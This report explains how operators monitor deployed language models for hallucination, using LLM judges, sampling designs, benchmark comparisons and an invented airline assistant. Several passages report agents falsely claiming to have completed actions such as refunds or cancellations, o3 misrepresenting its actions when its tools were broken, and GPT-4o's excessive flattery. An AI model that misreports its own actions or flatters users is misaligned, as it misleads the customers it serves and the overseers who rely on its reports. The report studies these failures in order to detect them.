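# Monitoring deployed language models for new patterns of hallucination

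## What is being monitored, and the steps of the work

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to text. Companies use them as support agents, search tools and assistants that take actions in other software. Their output reads equally well whether it is right or wrong. A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false, or that its sources do not support, presented as true. This includes false accounts of what the model itself did. Hallucinations persist in the newest models, and the questions, documents and model versions behind a service keep changing. Some operators therefore check samples of the live output every week to learn how often the system states false things and whether it has started to state new ones.

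An operator that does not check its chatbot's answers may still learn from a customer that one was misleading. In February 2023 a passenger named Moffatt emailed Air Canada a screenshot in which the airline's chatbot gave a 90-day window for requesting a reduced fare. Three days later, according to the decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The tribunal awarded $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, essentially the difference between the bereavement fare and the price Moffatt had paid, according to Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. *A Word of Caution*, a note on the case by the law firm McMillan, points out that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all, so the answer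 may not have come from a language model.

### Three kinds of hallucination

Researchers commonly divide hallucinations into errors of factuality, meaning correctness about the world, and errors of faithfulness, meaning adherence to the input. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) both make this division. Models that can call tools, such as a booking system or a web search, also produce statements about their own actions, and a checker can't verify these statements against an encyclopaedia or a policy document. For monitoring, it is practical to sort hallucinations by the evidence a checker needs. The examples below come from an invented airline whose support assistant answers from policy documents.

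| Kind | Invented example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| False about the world | "You do not need a visa for this trip", when the traveller does | The destination country's current entry rules |
| Unsupported by the supplied documents | A promise of a cash refund that no policy grants | The policy documents as they stood at that moment |
| False account of the model's own actions | "I have cancelled your booking", with the booking still live | The log of tool calls, or the booking database |

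A checker must decide what to check a statement against before calling it false. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) formalise this by requiring whoever evaluates a model to state a reference world (the facts, documents or system state that count as true), a view (the part of that world the model could see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices, and a claim that nobody can evaluate is labelled "unknown". In their opening example, a model reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That answer might count as a hallucination in an evaluation of summaries but would not in an evaluation of general knowledge. The same problem arises in business software.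 In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, an account of production work at Meta, Luo and Gao (2026) note that the same statement can be correct for one business and a hallucination for another, because their catalogues and policies differ.

The operator also has to decide how to classify unsupported statements. Suppose the invented airline's assistant quotes a refund rule that appears in no document. Under the scheme of Liu and colleagues, the claim counts as unknown unless the operator declares its documents complete. An airline can reasonably do that for its own refund policy, since a customer will not get a refund that no policy grants. It can't do that for visa rules, because a visa rule can exist without appearing in the airline's policy documents.

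False claims by agents about their own actions can make up a large share of failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and a program compares the final state of the database with the state the task required. Of 393 failed airline runs, 45% ended with the agent claiming to have done something it had not, such as issuing a refund that left no trace in the database. These runs were about a tenth of all the airline runs. Five language models that read the transcripts could barely tell them from successful runs, apparently because they relied on the agent's confident closing sentences. Simulated customers are a weak guide to how often this happens in real traffic, but the result is a good reason to check agents' claims about their actions against the system's own records, preferably with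 a program.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) extends the term to an agent's actions when they are unfaithful to its instructions, its history or its current observations. Liu and colleagues treat planning errors separately, which is more useful for monitoring false statements. For example, an assistant that rebooks the wrong flight and accurately reports doing so has made a serious mistake but has not hallucinated.

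### Emerging patterns

An emerging pattern is a recurring kind of hallucination that is new, newly frequent, or newly present in some part of the traffic. Monitoring teams call a defined part of the traffic, such as one language, topic or customer group, a slice. The invented airline's assistant, which has always misquoted the baggage allowance occasionally, might do so three times as often one month. Or it might start making the error in Portuguese conversations after making it only in English ones. It might also begin to make a mistake that is on nobody's list. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes such a case, in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented the action as a search.

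Counting known errors slice by slice will reveal both of the baggage cases, but it will miss errors that have no category yet, so someone has to look for those.

### Monitoring, testing and filtering

Monitoring works on production traffic, the real conversations and tasks that a deployed system handles. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, AI 800-4) defines monitoring broadly, as any measurement, continuous or not, made once a system is at least partly in operation.

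Testing before release uses prompts that somebody chose. OpenAI describes the usual mix as synthetic prompts, handwritten ones, and production prompts picked because they are difficult, high in severity or adversarial. Such a set is good for provoking rare and serious failures but is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will meet ordinary ones. Tests can also pass while the product misleads people. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) follows one production agent system whose 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks all passed during most of its silent failures. The most productive way to detect failures was to have a person look at the product as a user would. The study selected incidents that the tests had missed, so it cannot show how much the tests caught.

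A filter inspects an answer before the customer sees it and either blocks it or lets it through. It has to be fast, and each of its mistakes affects a customer. A monitor usually checks the answer after it has gone out, which is too late to help that customer. But it can run more slowly, use evidence that arrives days later, and miss many individual errors while still giving a sound estimate of how common they are.

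### The judge and its errors

Few operators could pay people to read everything, so many use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to assess another model's output, here for hallucination. The judge receives a conversation, some evidence and instructions, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that an ordinary judge works only from the material it is given and cannot fetch a missing document that would decide the verdict.

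Judges miss some hallucinations and flag some sound outputs, and three terms help measure these errors. Suppose that 4% of the invented airline's conversations contain a hallucination and that the team draws 1,000 at random. About 40 of them contain a hallucination and 960 are sound. The judge flags 32 of the 40, so its sensitivity, the share of real hallucinations that it flags, is 80%. It passes 912 of the 960 sound conversations, so its specificity, the share of sound outputs that it passes, is 95%. It wrongly flags the other 48. Only 32 of its 80 flags are right, so its precision, the share of flags that are real hallucinations, is 40%.

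In this invented case, the apparent rate, which is the share of outputs the judge flags before any correction, is 8%, while the true rate, or prevalence, is 4%. A manager who sees only the apparent rate will think the assistant hallucinates twice as often as it does. Even a judge with ordinary accuracy can produce this gap, because conversations without hallucinations outnumber the others by 24 to one, and wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more false flags than correct ones. A short formula links the two rates once the team has estimated the judge's sensitivity and specificity on conversations that people have also labelled.

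Teams can go a long time without making that estimate. Luo and Gao report that a panel of judges at Meta had been in production for over a year before anyone measured it against audited live conversations. The panel scored −0.022 at detecting failures of the agent itself, as opposed to gaps in the information the business had supplied. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.550 over later rounds of auditing and revision.

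### One wrong refund answer, from record to retest

The events and figures in this example are invented. The airline's assistant handles 100,000 conversations a week, about 10,000 of them on refunds. On Monday the airline adds a page to its policy documents that lets passengers with a doctor's note change their flight without paying the change fee. On Tuesday a customer with the cheapest kind of ticket, which is not refundable, writes that she is ill. The assistant answers that she will get her money back within ten days if she sends a doctor's note, though no document grants such a refund.

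The service records the conversation, the documents the assistant retrieved, any tool calls, and the model version. The team's weekly random sample of 1,000 conversations includes this one. It had a one in a hundred chance of being picked, but the assistant is giving other people the same answer, so one of their conversations would probably have been picked if hers had not. The judge receives the answer and the relevant policy pages. The new page waives a fee but grants no refund, so the judge flags the conversation.

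A single flag is weak evidence, since three in five are false alarms, so the team counts flags by topic each week. In an ordinary week the judge flags about 80 conversations in the sample, including 8 of the 100 or so about refunds. This week it flags 95, including 23 about refunds. Chance alone would push the total to 95 or more in about one week in twenty, but it would almost never raise the refund count from 8 to 23. If the judge errs on refund conversations at its usual rates, the share that misinform the customer has risen from 4% to about 24%, or some 2,000 more misinformed customers a week. An alarm set on the refund count goes off, but one set on the total might well not have.

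Somebody then reads the 23 conversations and finds the same mistake in 16 of them. The team names it "fee waiver read as refund" and describes it precisely enough for a colleague to apply the description, so they can count it from then on. The fix is to rewrite the page so that it explicitly says the waiver does not make a ticket refundable.

To retest, the team replays recent refund conversations through the corrected assistant and judges the new answers. This method is based on OpenAI's deployment simulation, which removes the old replies from recent production conversations and generates new ones with a candidate model. The team also checks for new false statements, such as telling passengers who qualify for the fee waiver that they don't. After release, the weekly sample shows whether refund flags fall back towards 8.

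### The state of practice

It is hard to say how many organisations run anything like this full loop. NIST AI 800-4 is the broadest account of the difficulties. For it, Rao and colleagues began with 23 papers, held three online workshops in April and May 2025, and extended the reading to 87 papers with a cut-off in June. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. The report puts attendance at over 250, though the figures it lists for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, and the quotations come from notes. The resulting catalogue covers the problems practitioners raised in mid-2025 but does not show how widespread each one is.

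The catalogue sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Hallucination appears only as an example in the introduction, but it fits most naturally under functionality, which covers whether a system continues to work as intended, and several of the difficulties apply to it directly. The most basic is the lack of ground truth. Correct labels for live output are often late, expensive or never available, so an operator has little to check a judge against. Participants also asked how to set a baseline, such as the invented airline's usual 8 refund flags, and how far a measurement should move before anyone acts. They found it hard to detect drift, the gradual change in a system's inputs or performance. Logs are scattered across distributed infrastructure, which makes it especially hard to check what a model did against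 what it claimed. Practitioners also lacked trusted standards for all of this, including how to respond to an anomaly.

Other studies suggest that much quality checking is still informal. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) claims, without giving figures, that few organisations can reliably assess output quality in production beyond error rates and response times. Twelve practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) described starting with "vibe checks", and the automated tests they tried on production systems were often "bordering on useless".

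People remain the main safeguard. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of respondents relied on human checking and 52% on LLM judges, with 39% combining the two. But human review does not keep pace with a fast rollout. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how human annotation should interact with LLM judges, and the report does not answer the question. The case-study teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* that used judges sent the answers on which the judge had low confidence to experts, and had people check a random share of the rest. The random checks guard against cases where the judge is confident but wrong. In the system that *When Errors Become Narratives* describes, a language model reviewing each day's output caught a real fabrication, but on another occasion it wrongly reported that a text had been cut short.

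## Why one benchmark result does not describe a system in use

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. An operator often has a benchmark score before it starts monitoring, either from the company that sells the model or from its own tests before launch. That score measures how one version of the system answered one set of questions. Both the system and the questions change once the assistant is live, so the score is not a reliable estimate of how often customers will get wrong answers.

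Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, argues that existing benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning but reveal little about whether a system stays stable over time. The paper lists fifteen ways deployed systems fail, including unfamiliar inputs, regressions after an update and tools that stop working. Vinay collected these from the literature, so the list is useful for deciding what to monitor but does not show how common each failure is.

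### Four changes that make a result out of date

Most obviously, users' questions change. This is domain shift, a difference between the data a team used to test or calibrate a system and the data it now receives. At an airline, a strike or a new route that brings in Portuguese speakers might cause it. Domain shift affects judges as well as assistants, since a detector tuned on one kind of text can fail on another.

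A test usually contains only the wording its writer thought of, but a model may answer differently when a customer words the same question another way. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes an experiment in which four models answered 402 questions from three public benchmarks, five times in each of seven equivalent wordings. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, rewording a question changed whether the answer was right more often than repeating it did. The small model Qwen-3 8B, for example, gave inconsistent answers in 6.6% of repeats and 17.2% of rewordings on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The four models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be more consistent.

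A test's answers can also go out of date when the facts or documents change. Suppose the invented airline's test gives €50 as the correct fee for changing a flight, and the airline then abolishes the fee. An assistant that answers from the updated page will fail that question, while one that still quotes the old fee will pass. The team can avoid this by recording which document each answer comes from and reviewing the answer whenever the document changes.

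Changes to the model or its instructions are easier to miss, because the product's name may stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and performance document for that release, describes GPT-5 in ChatGPT as several models behind a router, a program that picks one for each message. OpenAI kept training the router on user behaviour, and a smaller model took over when a user reached the usage limit. Two people could therefore ask the same question on the same afternoon and get answers from models with different error rates. OpenAI also reports that in 2025 it responded to excessive flattery in an earlier model, GPT-4o, by withdrawing a newly deployed version and editing the remaining version's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. Test results for the withdrawn version then no longer applied to the model people were using.

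Published scores can also change. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI raised some of the evaluation figures for its GPT-6 Astra model around the launch in September 2026 and continued to change others afterwards. An operator that relies on a supplier's figure should record the date it read that figure.

Finally, operators add and remove tools, and tools break. An assistant with web search can look up a visa rule that it would otherwise have to remember. If the search fails, the assistant may say so or may invent a result, and a test in which every tool works would not show which. OpenAI tested this by disabling tools or making them return error codes. On browsing tasks with broken tools, its o3 model misrepresented what it had done or how it had reached its answer in 61% of responses, and the newer gpt-5-thinking did so in 11%.

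The software around a model can affect its results even when no tool fails. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% inside a specialised software layer that rival developers could not use. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure hallucination, but an operator that runs a model in its own software is also using a setup that nobody else has tested.

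### How a strike raises the error rate

Simple arithmetic shows how much a change in what users ask can do on its own. The overall error rate is the average of the rates for each topic, weighted by the topic's share of the traffic:

overall rate = sum over topics of (share of traffic × error rate)

The table applies this to the invented airline's 100,000 weekly conversations before and after a strike. The figures are also invented, and the topic split is separate from the one in the earlier refund example.

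| Topic | Error rate | Share before | Conversations with an error | Share after | Conversations with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 2% | 40% | 800 | 30% | 600 |
| Baggage | 3% | 30% | 900 | 10% | 300 |
| Rebooking | 6% | 20% | 1,200 | 50% | 3,000 |
| Special assistance | 11% | 10% | 1,100 | 10% | 1,100 |
| All topics | 4.0% before, 5.0% after | 100% | 4,000 | 100% | 5,000 |

The overall error rate rises from 4.0% to 5.0%, although the assistant is exactly as accurate on every topic as before. As a result, 1,000 more customers a week get a wrong answer. Engineers who search the latest model update for a new fault will not find one. They would do better to improve the assistant's answers about rebooking, which now account for three in five errors.

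To separate the two possible causes, the team can split the change in the overall rate into two sums:

change = sum of (old share × change in error rate) + sum of (change in share × new error rate)

The first sum is the effect of changes in the rate within each topic, and the second is the effect of the new mix of topics. After the strike, the first sum is zero and the second is one percentage point. Recalculating the new week's rate with the old topic shares gives 4.0% again.

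A change in the mix of topics can also hide a real rise in errors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the shares in a quiet month are 50% refunds, 35% baggage, 10% rebooking and 5% special assistance. An edit to the prompt then doubles the error rate on rebooking to 12%. The overall rate is 3.8%, slightly better than usual. With the old shares it would be 5.2%, and the team would notice the problem.

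The people who write a fixed test choose its mix of topics. If the airline's engineers wrote the same number of questions on each topic, the test would give an error rate of 5.5%, even with the same assistant and the same error rate on each topic. The questions within a topic also change. After a strike, more of the rebooking questions might involve connections on other airlines, which the assistant may get wrong more often. The error rate on rebooking would then rise too, and the team would have to divide the topic into subtopics to find out why.

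### Why GPT-5 had error rates of 9.6% and 47%

In August 2025 OpenAI published hallucination figures for the same models on a benchmark and on prompts that resembled production traffic. The two sets of figures differ greatly. The table compares the two main GPT-5 models, the fast gpt-5-main and the slower gpt-5-thinking, with their predecessors. The figures for production-like prompts come from OpenAI's chart of factuality in ChatGPT.

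| Model | Wrong claims, production prompts, browsing on | Responses with a major error, same prompts | Wrong answers, SimpleQA, no web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 52% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 40% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 46% |

For the production figures, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models search the web. A grading model, also with web access, looked for false claims. The 9.6% is the share of all gpt-5-main's factual claims that the grader marked as false. An average response contained about six correct claims, so a response with one mistake could still add several correct claims to the total.

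SimpleQA consists of short factual questions with known answers. The 47% is a share of these questions, each answered once. The models had to answer from memory, and the questions are hard enough that GPT-4o got only 44% of them right. Few ChatGPT users mainly ask for obscure facts with search turned off.

The questions and the unit of counting also changed between the 9.6% and 47% results, so the gap between them doesn't measure the benefit of browsing. Isolating that benefit requires running the same prompts with search on and off. OpenAI ran that comparison on prompts from two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore, which ask for detailed answers about people, places and concepts. It reports that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with and without search.

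SimpleQA also poorly predicted how much users would gain from the new models. Between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by about an eighth, from 46% to 40%, while the share of wrong claims on production prompts fell by almost two thirds. GPT-4o did worse than o3 on SimpleQA, but on production prompts slightly more of o3's responses contained a major error. One possible reason is that o3 made more claims per response, which gave it more chances to be wrong, though the difference is small enough that it may be noise.

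The production figures depend on a grader working without an answer key, a weakness that SimpleQA largely avoids. People who checked the grader's claims agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. That is reassuring about missed errors, but the exact rate remains uncertain. The figures also describe ChatGPT's very mixed traffic in 2025, so an airline assistant that answers from policy documents could do much better or worse.

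### What AA-Omniscience counts as a hallucination rate

A newer benchmark of the SimpleQA kind covers current models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from a firm that tests AI models independently, asks 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering, and gives the models no tools. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The firm defines the hallucination rate as follows:

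hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, so it can be very different from the share of users who would be misinformed. A model that got 2,970 of 3,000 questions right and the other 30 wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that got 300 right and 270 wrong and declined the other 2,430 would have a rate of 10%, although it would have given nine times as many wrong answers.

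The choice of denominator would change OpenAI's SimpleQA figures too. In those tests, gpt-5-main was right on 46% of questions, wrong on 47%, and left 7% unanswered, so its hallucination rate by the AA-Omniscience formula would be 87%. The formula is good at separating models that get similar shares of questions right but differ in how often they decline to answer. Two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 24% and 22% of the same questions right. But o4-mini was wrong on 75%, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on only 26% because it declined to answer about half.

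Leading models still differ widely in this respect. At the end of October 2026, Artificial Analysis listed rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Effort is a setting for how long a model reasons before it answers. That month, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

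The firm's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and it can be used to convert some of these rates into shares of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the list, answered 68% correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% incorrectly. Its hallucination rate by the firm's formula is therefore roughly 70%. An operator choosing between them has to decide whether nine more right answers per hundred questions are worth about 17 more wrong ones. The trade is probably not worthwhile for an airline whose assistant can pass a customer to a human agent.

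These rates are much lower than the best models' rates a year earlier. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The leader, Gemini 3 Pro, had a hallucination rate of 88%.

In October 2026, however, Artificial Analysis changed the benchmark's questions, and it warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. It removed questions that most models could already answer, corrected faulty ones and added others. It measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The change in questions could account for this difference, so the higher rate does not by itself show that OpenAI's models had become more prone to guessing.

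A low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is a reason to hope that the invented airline's assistant will decline to answer when its documents contain no answer. The benchmark does not test this directly, because its questions come without documents. A model that declines to answer when it doesn't know an obscure fact could still misread a refund policy.

### Right once and right every time

Most benchmark scores also don't show how consistently a system answers the same question, which matters in use. In many tests, the system answers each question only once. Suppose the invented assistant gives a wrong answer to a common question one time in 50. A test that includes the question once has a 98% chance of missing the fault. If 1,000 customers ask it in a week, about 20 will get a wrong answer.

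*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Given four tries, each of the five could solve at least one prompt in every family, so they were failing at tasks they could do at least some of the time.

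Part of this drop follows from multiplication. Four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right only 89% of the time. The lower figure is still relevant because the same multiplication applies when a customer asks four questions in one conversation.

The exam's error rates should not be read as rates for everyday use. The exam includes a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four tries, which makes the exam harder than a random set of easy questions. Images also account for much of the difficulty, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. That result is more relevant to an airline whose customers send photographs of damaged luggage than to one whose assistant handles only text.

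Repeated runs can separate models that score similarly on one run. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, on engineering problems. The margins of error for their first-run scores overlapped. Over three runs, Astra solved all 25 problems in one group every time, while Sol solved only 16 of them all three times.

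### What benchmarks are good for

Production error rates are hard to compare between operators because their customers ask different things. A team that wants to know which of two models guesses less needs to ask both the same questions, as a benchmark does. Artificial Analysis tests all models with the same prompting strategy and scoring criteria, but acknowledges that its overall index may not apply directly to every use.

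Benchmarks also have the advantage of known answers, so a grader only needs to check whether a reply matches, which is usually not possible with live traffic.

Fixed questions also make it easy to catch regressions, which are things a new version does worse than the old one. The invented airline might keep 400 questions with up-to-date answers and run them before releasing any change to the prompt. The current version fails 12, and an edited prompt fails 40 because somebody deleted the sentence telling the assistant to quote only the policy pages. The team learns this within an hour, before the assistant has misinformed anyone. The set can include 50 questions about medical oxygen on board. The subject might come up only twice a month in live traffic, but a wrong answer could be dangerous.

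A fixed test can measure improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Both models were evaluated on the same test, so a change in users' questions cannot explain the fall.

There is some evidence that results on a well-chosen fixed set of prompts can predict a model's behaviour in production. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for flattery on a fixed set of messages resembling production traffic, and gpt-5-main's score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. When OpenAI then gave the new model to some users, flattery in a random sample of responses was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users. This evidence covers only one behaviour and one pair of models, and the live figures were preliminary. SimpleQA, which resembles production traffic much less, did not predict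 the size of the gain in accuracy.

Benchmarks can help an operator choose which models to try, particularly when the tasks resemble the operator's own. Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert questions, is 41% mathematics. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* advises people in fields such as customer service to devise their own tests instead. An airline might start with Artificial Analysis' version of τ³-Banking, in which agents search a bank's knowledge base and complete multi-step support tasks. It might then write questions from its own policies.

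A benchmark can also justify stopping a release. If a new version fails many questions that the old one answered correctly, the team has found a problem, regardless of how the new version handles production traffic. A good score is weaker evidence, because the new version may have started making mistakes on subjects the test leaves out, so the team should also replay recent production conversations before approving a release.

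The airline's managers cannot learn from a benchmark score how many customers the assistant misinformed last week, or whether that was more than the week before. A score is also not enough to justify removing the human check on special assistance. For both, the airline needs records of what its customers asked and what the assistant answered.

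## Choosing what to record and which conversations to check

A team can check an answer later only if it has kept the evidence the answer depended on. For example, the invented airline's mistaken promise of a refund within ten days in return for a doctor's note resembles a rule that an airline could well have. A judge has no reason to flag the promise from the conversation alone, and needs the retrieved page to tell that the promise has no support.

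Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much the source text helps by giving three judges the same outputs with and without it. On one public benchmark, the source raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing scores 0.5) from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. The worst judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The researchers also point out that standard judge templates have no place for the system prompt, the company's policy or the tool calls, so a team that adopts one may leave these out without noticing.

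### What to store with each answer

The table lists the minimum for the invented airline. The document index is the searchable collection of pages from which the assistant retrieves passages.

| What to store | A question the team could not otherwise answer |
|---|---|
| The full conversation and the system prompt | Had the customer said that her ticket was non-refundable? |
| The text of the retrieved passages | Did any of them promise a refund? |
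| Tool calls, with their results and error messages | Did the assistant really cancel the booking? |
| The versions of the model and the prompt | Did the mistake begin with an update? |
| The version of the document index, with the dates each page was in force | What was the airline's policy that day? |

A link to the policy page is not enough, because the page may change. If the airline later introduced medical refunds, a judge that followed the link would mark the earlier wrong answer as correct. Rerunning the search is also risky, because it may return different passages. Kumar and colleagues found that a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

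If the search missed the page that settles the question, an answer may agree with every retrieved passage and still be wrong. To check such an answer, the team needs the whole index as it stood at the time of the search.

Gaps in the version history can mislead an LLM judge. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice that an answer cites a document which a newer one has replaced. They used 48 replacements of internet technical standards and deleted half of them from the record of replacements. Given only the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 errors involving the deleted replacements. When it also received the incomplete record, which listed the old document as still in force, it caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and the two other judges also did worse. When warned that the record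 was incomplete, three of the four judges again caught most of the errors it had caused them to miss, but false alarms rose again. The test covers one collection of documents and one kind of error, but it is a good reason to record every replacement of a policy page automatically.

The record given to the judge must also include the evidence. Langfuse makes software for logging and evaluating language models. Its *Hallucination detection for LLM apps* warns that its judges receive only the record they are pointed at. If the software logs the search step separately, the judge won't receive the retrieved passages unless someone copies them into the record it checks.

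Teams also have to keep logs long enough to check complaints that arrive late. A customer who expects a refund within ten days has no reason to complain before then, so a team that deletes its logs after a week will no longer have the conversation when she does.

### Which samples can estimate a rate

Checking every conversation is usually too expensive, so the team checks a sample. The team can use the sample to estimate the hallucination rate if every conversation had a known, nonzero chance of being picked. Only some of the usual sampling designs meet this condition.

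| Sample | Can it estimate the overall rate? | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Yes, directly | Tracking the overall rate |
| Fixed number per slice | Yes, after weighting each slice by its share of traffic | Comparing topics, languages or customer groups |
| Flagged by a cheap detector, plus a random share of the rest | Yes, after reweighting | Finding more cases for the same effort |
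| Flagged conversations only | No | Finding cases |
| User complaints | No | Finding cases, including some that judges miss |

In a uniform sample, every conversation has the same chance. The 95% margin of error for a rate p in a sample of n conversations is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For the invented airline, with a rate of 4% and a sample of 1,000, the formula gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points either way, so the estimate will usually fall between 2.8% and 5.2%. The formula doesn't account for the judge's mistakes, which add uncertainty that the team has to estimate separately.

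Halving the margin of error takes four times as many conversations. The total volume of traffic hardly affects the margin, so a percentage of traffic is a poor guide to sample size. Langfuse suggests judging 5 to 10% of traffic to see the trend. At the invented airline, 5% is 5,000 conversations and gives a margin of about half a percentage point. For a service with 2,000 conversations a week and the same error rate, 5% is only 100 conversations and gives a margin of almost four points, about as large as the error rate itself.

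A uniform sample also gives imprecise hallucination rates for small slices of traffic. In the invented airline example, special assistance makes up 10% of traffic, so a sample of 1,000 conversations includes only about 100 on that topic. If 11% of those contain a hallucination, the margin of error is about six percentage points, and the rate could double before the team was confident it had changed.

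The team could instead draw 250 conversations from each of the four topics. With the invented error rates from the strike example, it would find about 55 hallucinations in 1,000 conversations, which overstates the overall rate. Weighting the rates for refunds, baggage, rebooking and special assistance by their usual shares of traffic corrects this:

(0.4 × 2%) + (0.3 × 3%) + (0.2 × 6%) + (0.1 × 11%) = 4.0%

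The margin for special assistance falls from six points to about four. The margin for refunds rises from 1.4 to 1.7 points, and the overall margin stays at 1.2. This is a good trade for an airline that worries most about passengers who need medical oxygen or a wheelchair.

### Reweighting a sample that a cheap detector has steered

A lightweight detector is a quick check that the team can run on all traffic. Langfuse gives the example of a short program that flags any answer containing a number absent from the retrieved text. This check takes little compute but is crude. It searches for digits, so it would flag "10 days" in the refund answer but miss "ten days".

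Suppose such a detector flags 5,000 of the invented airline's 100,000 weekly conversations, and 1,500 of those contain a hallucination. Another 2,500 of the 95,000 unflagged conversations also contain one. The team checks 500 conversations from each group and finds hallucinations in about 150 of the flagged ones and 13 of the rest. The raw rate in this sample, 163 in 1,000, is about four times the true rate of 40 in 1,000.

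To correct it, the team counts each hallucination as many times as the number of conversations it represents, which is one divided by its chance of being picked:

estimated rate = (sum of 1 ÷ chance of being picked, over the hallucinations found) ÷ all conversations

Each flagged conversation had a 1 in 10 chance of being checked, and each of the others had a 1 in 190 chance. The estimate is therefore (150 × 10 + 13 × 190) ÷ 100,000, or 4.0%. If the team had checked only flagged conversations, it would have learned nothing about the 2,500 hallucinations that the detector missed.

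This sample found about four times as many cases as a uniform one would have, but its margin of error is slightly larger, at 1.3 points. Each of the 13 cases from the unflagged group represents 190 conversations, so finding a few more or fewer by chance changes the estimate a lot. Liu (2019) derives a better split in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, which is about measuring rule-breaking videos on YouTube. The chance of picking an item should rise with the square root of the violation rate among items with similar detector scores. In the airline example, that means checking about 150 flagged conversations and 850 others. The team would then find about 67 hallucinations with a margin of error of 1.1 points, which is more cases and a smaller margin than the uniform sample would give.

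The gains are larger when violations are rarer and the detector is better. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system is more likely to sample posts with many views and a high risk score, and an LLM labels the sample. In three policy areas, adding the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11. The system measures banned content, but the sampling method also applies to hallucinations.

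In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, severely degrading the detector's risk score left the estimate almost unbiased but widened its confidence interval by 63%. The estimate avoids bias only if every item keeps some chance of selection. Liu recommends drawing between a tenth and a half of the sample without regard to the score, which also limits the weight of any one item.

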